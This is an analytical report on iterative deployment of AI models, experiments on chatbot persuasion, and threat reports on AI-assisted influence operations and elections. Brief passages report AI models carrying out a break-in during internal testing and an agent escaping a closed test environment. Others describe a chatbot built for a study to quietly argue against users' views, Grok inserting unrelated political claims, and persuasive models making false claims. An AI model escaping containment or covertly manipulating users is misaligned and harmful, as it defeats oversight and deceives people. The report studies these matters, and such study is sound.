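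Keeping models private doesn't fully protect the public either. OpenAI's models were still in internal testing when they carried out the break-in. Common Dreams reported in July 2026 that David Krueger, founder of the advocacy group Evitable, told OpenAI afterward to "stop putting my life at risk."

Learning from a release is of limited use if the developer can't act on the lesson, and a developer can't withdraw a model's weights once it has published them. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, therefore distinguishes open from closed iterative deployment. He thinks a company can responsibly be much more aggressive with a closed release because it has better options if something goes wrong. OpenAI accepted part of this argument in its 2025 text, saying that a developer thinking of sharing weights should consider how a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

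The argument for releasing models in steps therefore applies mainly to hosted models. For open weights, it depends on the low stakes of each step and on the claim that others will publish something similar. Even a hosted release has effects that outlast it. Mowshowitz mentions distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, and describes ChatGPT as a "starting gun" for spending on AI across the industry.

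Scammers and hackers also learn from each release, which gives them practice and shows them which requests the filters catch. But when a developer finds a new kind of misuse on a hosted model, it can update the safeguards for all users at once, whereas attackers who don't share their methods must each find a way around them. Defenders can also start earlier. Bernardi and colleagues suggest using the lag between the best models and the widely available ones to repair flaws before attackers have a model good enough to exploit them.

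Releasing a model in steps works better against cyberattacks than against disinformation. A company can give the people who maintain a web browser early access to a model, because it knows who they are. It can't do the same for everyone who might read a forged news story, although it could help the platforms and election officials who deal with forgeries.

**The steps may be too large.** Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often with minor changes between them. He said some of OpenAI's systems might differ considerably from earlier ones, and the company's claim that the differences are small did not convince him. Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment for the models of early 2025, but lists several earlier models, including GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1, that felt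 to him like jumps. He expects the most important jumps to be those where existing safety methods stop working.

Danger can also rise sharply when capability improves only moderately. Suppose an attack requires 20 consecutive steps. A model that performs each step correctly 80% of the time will complete about 1% of its attempts. If the next model gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete about 36%. A test of single steps would show a moderate improvement, and anyone who had studied misuse of the first model would have seen almost no successful attacks to learn from.

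OpenAI's best reply is that it can make the steps smaller by restricting access. In its 2025 text, OpenAI said that if risks became unacceptable it might limit a model to trusted users, deploy it in constrained environments, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. These options are sensible, but by offering them OpenAI concedes that the next step need not be a public release, which somewhat weakens iterative deployment as a defence of any particular launch.

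**OpenAI earns money when people use its models, so it has an interest in believing that use makes them safer.** Gary Marcus told Nolan that the 2025 text felt like "marketing" and was an excuse for releasing models without properly testing them in isolation. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected public share sales, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

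A conclusion can be true even if the company arguing for it stands to profit. OpenAI argued in 2022 that safety and profit often go together, since its customers strongly preferred models that it had trained to follow instructions. It also acknowledged that stronger systems would often take longer to evaluate, and that it would lose opportunities for profit as a result. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed test environment.

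The interest matters most when somebody has to decide that the stakes are no longer low. In 2023 OpenAI promised to change its plans significantly if the downsides of deployment came to outweigh the upsides, but it didn't say what would show this. Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI and is named first on its 2022 lessons, saw a danger in the 2025 text for this reason. He thought it treated concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that without such evidence the company would "just keep shipping". Mowshowitz supports the policy only if the company also uses its releases to learn when to stop.

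OpenAI moved towards such a condition on 30 November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They wanted shared rules so that cautious companies would not fall behind. Their proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Mizrahi had asked, but for advancing capability rather than selling a product. Constantin pointed out that they did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a way of "saying there are no limits".

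### How much a head start can buy

The claim that others will build such AI models anyway is about timing. A simple mathematical model, with invented numbers, illustrates the timing.

Suppose a new AI system can find a certain kind of software flaw. Defenders need T months to adapt, counted from the day they first get this capability. They have it alone for h months, after which the developer releases it to everyone. Actors without safety limits obtain the capability from somewhere else after L months. Attackers can begin after h months or L months, whichever is sooner, and people are exposed from then until the defenders finish:

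exposure = T − (the smaller of h and L), and never below zero

Let T be 9 months and L be 6 months.

| Planned head start (h) | Time defenders really have it alone | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0 months | 9 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 8 months | 6 months | 3 months |

A head start of eight months leaves three months of exposure rather than one, because attackers get their own version in month six. Even a head start of eight years would leave three months. Each month of restraint up to L therefore removes a month of exposure, and restraint beyond L removes no more.

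To reduce exposure further, the developer has to shorten T, for example by helping more defenders use the model, or lengthen L, for example by guarding its weights against theft. A longer L helps only if the developer uses the extra time to give defenders a longer head start. If the head start stays at three months, exposure is six months whether the others need six months or sixty to catch up.

In August 2026, Leicht observed in *Locked Down* that only a few safety-conscious organisations had access to models above a certain level of danger, and he thought bad-faith actors would eventually get access too. If he is right, L is finite, which is a reason to give defenders a capability early but not to give it to everyone on the same day, since that produces the longest exposure in the table. The fifth premise therefore supports vetted access at least as well as public release.

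Defences that rely on public experience are an exception. If people learn to distrust cloned voices only after the technology is in general use, T doesn't begin during a private head start. Holding the model back until month six then postpones the nine months of exposure without shortening them. An early release could still help if the early version is less dangerous than later ones, because people would learn from a milder threat.

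The model counts months of exposure but leaves out how much harm happens in each month, which differs depending on whether two skilled groups have a capability or everybody does. It assumes that a release's safeguards stop no attackers. It uses the same T for all defenders, although a large software company may finish in weeks and a small hospital may take years. It also treats L as independent of the developer's choices, but a release may help rivals copy the AI model and so shorten L. The benefits of the release to ordinary users are not included.

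The argument also covers only one capability. If a comparable new capability arrives every six months and defenders need nine months to adapt to each, they will still be working on the first when the second arrives. Small steps don't solve that problem unless they are also far enough apart.

### What would count for or against each premise

A year without known harm after a release is poor evidence for iterative deployment. The safeguards may have worked, but the danger may also have been small, or misuse may have gone unnoticed. More specific observations would be better evidence.

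| Premise | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories can't foresee all misuse | Serious misuse keeps taking forms that no pre-release test covered | Tests and outside experts had described nearly all the serious misuse that later occurred |
| Use reveals misuse while stakes are low | Developers detect new misuse early and stop it before much harm follows | The first sign of a new misuse is a major loss, or victims find it long before the developer does |
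| Society needs time and experience | Defenders with early access repair more flaws, and people who have met AI fakes are harder to fool | Defenders do as well from forecasts alone, or losses stay the same despite years of experience |
| Small steps let lessons carry over | Results and safeguards from one model predict how the next will behave | Safeguards that held for one model fail on the next, or success at whole attacks jumps between releases |
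| Others will build such models anyway | Rivals match a capability within months even when its first developer keeps it private | Rivals stay far behind unless they can copy a release, or an agreement to hold back lasts |

The last row is the hardest to fill in, because nobody can observe how fast rivals would have moved if a model had stayed private. The best available test is to see how fast rivals match a capability that one company has announced but withheld. This test is imperfect because rivals learn from the announcement that the capability is possible.

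## Experiments on whether AI changes people's minds

In surveys, experts rank disinformation high among their worries, but it does most of its harm by changing what people believe or do. Researchers have tested whether AI can do this by having volunteers read AI-written messages or talk with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. In these experiments, the newest chatbots shift opinions more than skilled human persuaders do. But unlike the general public, the volunteers had agreed to read the messages or talk with the chatbot.

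### How an experiment measures persuasion

Suppose researchers want to know whether AI could persuade people to support a new road. They ask 900 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they agree that the town should build it, then randomly split them into three groups of 300. One group reads an AI's argument for the road, another reads a human campaigner's, and a control group reads about gardening. Everyone then rates their agreement again.

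Suppose all three groups start with an average of 40. Afterwards the control group averages 41, the group that read the human text 46, and the group that read the AI text 50. The control group read no persuasive text, so its one-point rise must have some other cause, and the researchers subtract it from the other two changes. That leaves an effect of 5 points for the human text and 9 for the AI text. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the groups should be alike in other respects, and the 4-point difference is probably due to the texts.

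A 9-point effect is a change in the average rating, not in the percentage of people who support the road. Someone who moves from 20 to 29 still opposes it, while someone who moves from 46 to 55 now supports it. Some researchers report the change in the average rating and others the change in the share of supporters, which can be much larger. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, report both for one kind of conversation, which moved opinions by 0.49 on a five-point scale, or about 12 points out of 100, and votes in an imaginary referendum by 21 points.

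### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Huang and Wang combined 121 experiments on early AI systems and found no difference between AI and human communicators in how far they shifted attitudes, according to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*. Two later studies, Goldstein and colleagues' 2024 study of propaganda and *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), used language models based on GPT-3. The 2025 study found that AI-written messages changed readers' views even on divisive policies such as a ban on assault weapons.

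Conversations with AI change people's minds more than written messages from it do. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from UK adults who each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. Talking with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 had an effect 41% to 52% larger than reading a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

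Larger models were only slightly more persuasive, with ten times as much computing power in training adding about 1.6 points. How developers refined a model after its initial training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

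The team also had a second model pick the reply most likely to persuade from a dozen drafts. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, matching an earlier version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could therefore use the same method to match that version without using a hosted model.

Overall, fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims accurate, but accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. David Rand, a senior researcher on the study, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that a model pushed for more facts runs out of solid ones and has to add weaker ones. In the most persuasive set-ups, which moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

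The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered, whether or not they were true. A propagandist therefore gains little by lying when honest arguments could support a position, but false claims may work almost as well when honest arguments couldn't.

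Rand also worked on an experiment by Lin and colleagues about candidates in real elections, which Nature published at the same time. Participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported one candidate (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). The models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek (The Star, *Studies*, 2025).

Chatbots shifted voters' views more in Canada and Poland than in the United States. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the shift was about 10 points. Perhaps most Americans had already made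 up their minds about Trump. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, Rand said that about one in 25 US participants reported a change in how they intended to vote, compared with one in ten in Canada and Poland.

About a third of the effect remained after a month. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but the chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries. When the researchers stopped a model from using facts, it became much less persuasive.

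Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found no overall benefit from telling models to use facts. The instruction helped Claude models a little but roughly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 points to 11.0, measured as a change in the share of people on the chatbot's side. Chen and colleagues also point out that a model forbidden to use facts may simply argue badly, which would make facts look more important than they are. Giving more information seems to make many models more persuasive, but not all.

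### Whether newer models persuade more

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with 19,145 participants, in August and November 2025. In the first, conversations with AI raised support for a proposal on immigration by 20.3 points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. An earlier study in a similar setting, using the older Claude 3.5, had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. That suggests AI has become somewhat more persuasive, although a video of under a minute takes less of people's time than a seven-turn conversation.

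Between the two experiments, AI developers released models that were much better at coding and science. On the minimum wage, Claude's effect rose from 15.9 points to 16.7 and GPT's from 11.7 to 14.5, while Gemini's fell from 14.1 to 13.6. The models argued both sides in the second experiment but only one in the first, so small differences mean little, but persuasion clearly didn't improve as sharply as coding and science did. Across both experiments, a model declined to argue its assigned side in only one conversation.

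In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI-generated content could be as effective as human-written content in experiments. That now looks too cautious for conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several kinds of human persuader, including debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and who chose the issues they expected to argue best. The study measured effects on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

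| Persuader | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI models | About 13 points |

The 13 points are more than the 10.6 that models with similar instructions achieved in the 2024 and 2025 experiments. But the rise may not be due to better models, because the debaters' choice of issues may also have helped the AI.

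AI's advantage came from how much it could write. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, whereas debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. In short replies under a news story, an AI might therefore do no better than a champion debater, though it could write to thousands of people at once. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, and whether they felt lied to was almost unrelated to how much of what a persuader said was inaccurate.

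Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. A campaign trying to influence an election this way would probably need to reach people shortly before they vote, or keep talking to them.

What people do matters more to a campaign than their opinions. A separate study of 14,779 UK adults, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), had models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures, and giving facts about the issue was the least effective way to get people to sign. The extra signatures came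 mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause. AI might therefore affect an election more by getting supporters to vote than by converting opponents, and studies that measure only opinions would miss this effect.

### What personalisation adds

Many people fear that AI will use personal data to find the argument that works on each person. The best-known evidence comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 900 participants. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), GPT-4 with personal information succeeded 64.4% of the time, and its odds of persuading were 81.2% higher than those of a human without such information.

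The two figures seem to describe the same result. Two evenly matched persuaders would each do better half the time, and raising one side's odds by 81.2% increases its share to 64.4%. GPT-4 had personal data and the humans it was compared with did not, so some of its advantage may come from being a better persuader even without the data. To isolate the effect of tailoring, researchers have to compare the same model with and without the data.

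In the Science study, Hackenburg and colleagues personalised messages in three ways. They gave models a participant's explanation of their views, trained models on personal details such as age and party, and used those details to choose between possible replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

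One plausible reason is that a chatbot already adapts to what a person tells it, so knowing their age and party adds little. Personal data might still help a campaign decide whom to contact. If AI is best at getting sympathisers to act, a list of sympathisers could be more useful than personalised messages. These experiments don't test that, because the researchers choose who takes part.

### Whether people can recognise AI content

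People are only a little better than chance at spotting AI content, so they may not know when to dismiss it. *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) asked 504 people to judge whether short news texts came from a human or a machine, and whether they were real or fake. Participants recognised 58.4% of the AI texts, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, but only 44.6% of the AI texts that were true. They were better at spotting fake news, at 68.1%, but got worse at this as they read more items. The newest model in the test was GPT-4o, so text from current models may be harder to recognise.

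Similarly, people in a 2025 Microsoft study identified AI-generated images correctly 62% of the time, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The same paper reports that software for verifying a speaker's identity makes errors up to 23% of the time when tested with high-quality synthetic speech.

Recognising AI may not protect people from persuasion. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that an AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), but it still changed their views. Suspicion about a model's motives may help more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a model persuades people less when they think it is biased. The source matters more for images and voices, because a cloned voice deceives by seeming to belong to someone the listener trusts.

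### Winning an audience

Nearly all these experiments skip the hardest part of a real campaign, which is getting people to engage at all. Researchers pay people to take part, and in the comparison with expert persuaders, conversations about policy lasted a median of 14 minutes. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* quotes the political scientist Ethan Porter as saying that outside an experiment it will be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots". Participants also usually hear one argument and give their opinion straight afterwards, whereas voters hear from the other side too.

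Chatbots that people use every day might not have this problem. A user could ask for help with a budget and get a political opinion along with the answer. Velez and colleagues tested this idea between August and October 2026 with 3,160 registered voters in three US states. They built a chatbot for everyday tasks and gave participants four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view on universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Some of the other participants used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

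The quiet version moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In the imaginary referendum, these shifts amounted to 1 point and 21 points. The quiet chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen the subject mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics for everyone, and the share rose to 60%.

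Lack of exposure explains only part of the weak result. Even if the whole effect came from the 60% who saw a mention, the effect on them would be about 0.06 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark seems to be much weaker than an argument. The chatbot could be more forceful, but then users might notice, as they did in May 2025 when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations.

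This result gives some support to doubts, raised when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework, that laboratory tests of persuasion could predict real harm. But it concerns one policy that few people discuss. Before an election, users may bring up the candidates, which would give a biased chatbot many more chances to influence them.

A small effect could also decide a close vote if it reaches enough people. Suppose a candidate trails by 480 votes in a district with 100,000 voters, so 241 of the rival's supporters must switch. If a full conversation converts four in 100 of them, the campaign needs about 6,000 conversations. If only one in ten people will talk for long enough, it must contact about 60,000 of the rival's supporters, but there are only about 50,000. If 25,000 of those supporters already use a chatbot that quietly favours the candidate, and it converts one in 100, then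 250 will switch, which is enough to win.

The figure of one in 100 matches the estimate by Velez and colleagues, which is so uncertain that the true effect on votes could be zero. Persuading people through chatbot conversations is also an option mainly for whoever controls a popular chatbot, such as its developer or a government that can pressure the developer. An outside propagandist would still have to find thousands of people willing to talk.

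## Records of real deception: influence operations, elections and fraud

Most propagandists that AI companies have caught could produce as much material as they liked, but hardly anyone read it. OpenAI and Anthropic describe such cases in threat reports, which cover misuse that each company found and stopped on its own service. The operations that did reach a real audience mostly used a radio station, news site or popular account that already had one.

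### What a company can and can't see

In the earlier example, a builder hires a firm that posts as forty fake parents in favour of a new road. If the firm writes the posts with a hosted chatbot, the chatbot's developer can see the requests and any progress reports that staff polish with it, but not whether any parent in the town read the posts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations. The company found most of them through its own monitoring and investigations. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, alerted it to an operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI alerted it to one in Kenya. When Anthropic's investigators suspect an account, they look for others under the same control and search the web for text that matches what the model wrote. The company then bans the accounts, names the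 organisation behind them if it can, and passes the details to other companies.

The company sees the material as it is produced, so it can often stop an operation early. Stopping operations early also makes the evidence about audiences harder to interpret. An operation that loses its accounts in its second month may have failed because nobody was interested or because it ran out of time.

Investigators can also miss operations altogether. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) put a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic calls its own the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. Nine such cases can't show how common these operations are or what share of them fail.

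### How the Breakout Scale works

Both companies rate an operation's spread on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. The builder's campaign would be in Category One if its posts stayed in one community on one platform. It would reach Category Two if the posts appeared on several platforms without spreading to other communities, or spread to other communities on a single platform. In Category Three, real users on several platforms pick up the posts. In Category Four, mainstream media carry the story, for example when the local newspaper quotes the fake parents. In Category Five, a celebrity repeats it, and in Category Six, the campaign leads to a change of policy or a call for violence.

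The categories record which barriers a campaign has crossed, which is a poor guide to how many people it reached. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), OpenAI put a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina at the low end of Category Four because regional news sites had carried some of its articles. The campaign's Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers. A content farm linked to Rybar, a Russian network with 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, probably reached far more people, but OpenAI put it in Category Three because it did not see mainstream outlets pick up the farm's material.

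Neither rating measures whether anyone changed their mind, which the experiments on persuasion at least try to do.

### Three operations and who carried their material

Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The operators had Claude write some articles from scratch and rewrite others from real journalists' work, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 fake commenters helped spread the links. The network's politics shifted, which Anthropic took as a sign that it worked for whoever was paying. Most of the articles drew little visible response, and Anthropic rated the operation Category Two.

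Anthropic says it stopped the network before it could build an audience. But the operators registered the sites in mid-2025, and the company's report covers activity it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so they had at least a few months to find readers. Even a legitimate new local paper might not find many readers in that time.

A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to prepare pro-Russian and anti-French material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station the Wagner Group created and funded in 2017. The station broadcast the material daily, and Telegram channels and local news outlets spread it further. Anthropic linked the operator to Wagner's former influence branch, now thought to be under Russia's foreign intelligence service, and rated the operation Category Four.

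AI mainly supplied labour, including scripts, talking points, employment contracts that demanded loyalty to Russia, and scores for deciding which staff to keep. It did not create the station's audience. The rating also needs some care, because the station was part of the operation from the start, unlike a newspaper that is fooled into quoting the builder's fake parents. Claude refused one of the operator's requests, which was to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them.

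The Malaysian case is a harder test because its operators used AI to create both the content and the means of distributing it. According to Anthropic, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company, sold access to a platform for manipulating elections. It ran about a thousand fake X accounts and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse. Its operators used census and voter data to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and produced fabricated dossiers on an opposition politician and on civil-society groups.

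The platform's dashboard showed figures in the millions for one senior official's account, and Anthropic saw a request for a million artificial views. Activity from fake accounts doesn't show any effect on voters, though such numbers might impress a customer. Anthropic could not verify the figures because they came from the operators' own software, and it found no sign that the material had spread into real communities.

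| Operation | What the operators made with AI | Who carried it | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| French agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Its own new websites and fake accounts | Two |
| Central African Republic | Scripts, talking points, contracts and staff scores | An established radio station, Telegram channels and local outlets | Four |
| Malaysia | Voter targeting, account software, articles and dossiers | About a thousand fake accounts and a fake news site | Two |

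These cases fit the idea that distribution is the bottleneck, but they differ in country, language and purpose. OpenAI's February report contains a cleaner comparison. A user linked to Rybar generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account. The most popular was posted by an account with over 600,000 followers and got more than 150,000 views. The least popular was posted by an account with 827 followers and got 57 views.

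The larger account had about 725 times as many followers and got about 2,600 times as many views. Followers probably explain most of the gap, though the larger account's tweet may also have been better or better timed. Nimmo made the same point about reach in May 2024, saying that propagandists would struggle without a credible way to get content in front of people (Michigan Public, 2024). Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the five operations OpenAI exposed that month rated above Category Two.

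### When writing wins distribution

Good writing can help an influence operation with distribution, because editors decide what to publish partly by reading it. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes an Iranian operation that invented seven authors, used ChatGPT to pitch and polish their articles, and placed almost 100 of them in small outlets around the world. Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles under four of the invented names. A post on Daily Kos, another of the outlets, is weaker evidence because it appeared in a section where anyone can publish without review.

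Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation like this would have struggled much more a few years ago. AI had helped it write text convincing enough for legitimate outlets to print. Poor English can therefore make propaganda harder to distribute, and AI removes that obstacle.

OpenAI's widest-reaching case up to October 2026 depended much less on AI. Russian operatives wrote in internal memos that they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one of the events took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entry.

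The operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of the work. OpenAI also found that they had claimed credit for some events they didn't cause. Operatives have good reason to exaggerate their results to keep their jobs, so their reports are better evidence of what they tried than of what they achieved.

In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described operators who promoted a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. Its website claimed to have famous experts and ranked countries in a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from other people's work. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts advertising the site. Those posts got few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally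 had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation as a whole at the lower end of Category Three.

Two Chinese-origin campaigns that OpenAI exposed in June had less success. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one group of accounts that posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills, and another that produced comments and cartoons against US tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI rated the tariffs campaign Category One. It did not rate the data-centre campaign but found no evidence of meaningful spread beyond the operators' own activity.

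OpenAI has an interest in this subject because it needs data centres and faces local opposition to them. A foreign campaign that hardly anyone saw is no evidence of whether the residents who object are right or sincere. OpenAI acknowledged that the operators were exploiting existing public concerns, but someone who read only a headline about the case might suspect the residents.

### Operators who use several companies' models

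Propagandists often use more than one AI model, so each company sees only part of what they do. The February report describes a Russian-origin account that wrote articles with ChatGPT and asked it for prompts to make images in Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes operators using other companies' tools to make videos. A man in Bangladesh had Claude write at least 300 false stories with accompanying image prompts. Anthropic thinks he probably took the prompts to another model, because Claude couldn't make pictures.

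A single refusal by an AI model may do little to stop an influence operation, as one Chinese case shows. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month, the user asked it to edit a status report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort employed hundreds of people, used thousands of fake accounts, and relied partly on locally run Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

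The campaign still attracted almost no attention. None of the videos OpenAI found on one of the campaign's YouTube channels had more than four views. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's social media accounts within days. Social media companies can therefore still stop material from an open-weight model.

### Elections in 2024 and 2026

The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalled that the 2024 US presidential election was supposed to be the "first AI election". Experts had warned that voters could face a flood of deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud. Some of this did happen. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls from a cloned voice of President Joe Biden telling them not to vote in the primary. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes Iranian accounts that used ChatGPT to produce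 articles and comments about the US and UK elections. The material appeared on five websites and under more than a dozen fake names on X.

Later reviews found far less AI deception in elections than the warnings had suggested. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in December 2024, examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, for example when a candidate used AI to translate a speech. They thought people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral AI fakes in the UK general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections, and found no evidence that the fakes had changed a result.

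Both reviews started from fakes that somebody had already identified, so they would miss any that spread unnoticed. Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard avoided this problem by collecting WhatsApp messages that several hundred users in Uttar Pradesh, India, received in the months before the 2024 election. This let them estimate that AI-generated content made up about 1% of the messages that had gone viral, though the estimate covers only one state and technology that is now old.

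By the US midterms of November 2026, campaigns were using AI openly. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. The multiple is so large partly because the 2024 figure was at most about $62,000. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads. Much of this spending may not have involved deception, since a campaign can use AI to make a picture of a sunset as well as a fake video of an opponent.

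The Republicans then lost both chambers of Congress. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his Senate race in Texas. Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning to use the technology.

The election result alone doesn't justify such a confident title. Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes. A simple comparison of heavily attacked candidates with others would also mislead, because campaigns attack hardest where they expect a close race. The result does make it hard to argue that a large advantage in AI advertising is enough to win an election. In September, Brumfiel (2026) had called the effect on turnout unclear in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere*. Turnout matters because,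 in experiments, AI was good at getting people who already agreed with a cause to act.

Measurements of covert deception in the midterms are less complete. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, had counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms on 12 platforms by 26 October, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). An appearance could be a post with ten readers or a million, and some of the claims may not have involved AI.

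Open Measures monitored social media around the election, and its *After the Vote* describes how thousands of accounts shared reports of power cuts and machine errors at polling places and speculated that somebody had caused the problems in order to stop Republicans from voting. As results came in, many of the same accounts called the totals statistically implausible. The rumours faded considerably after President Donald Trump said he was willing to accept the results, and his later posts questioning voting machines did not revive them widely. The people spreading these rumours started from real faults and vote counts, so they had little need for deepfakes.

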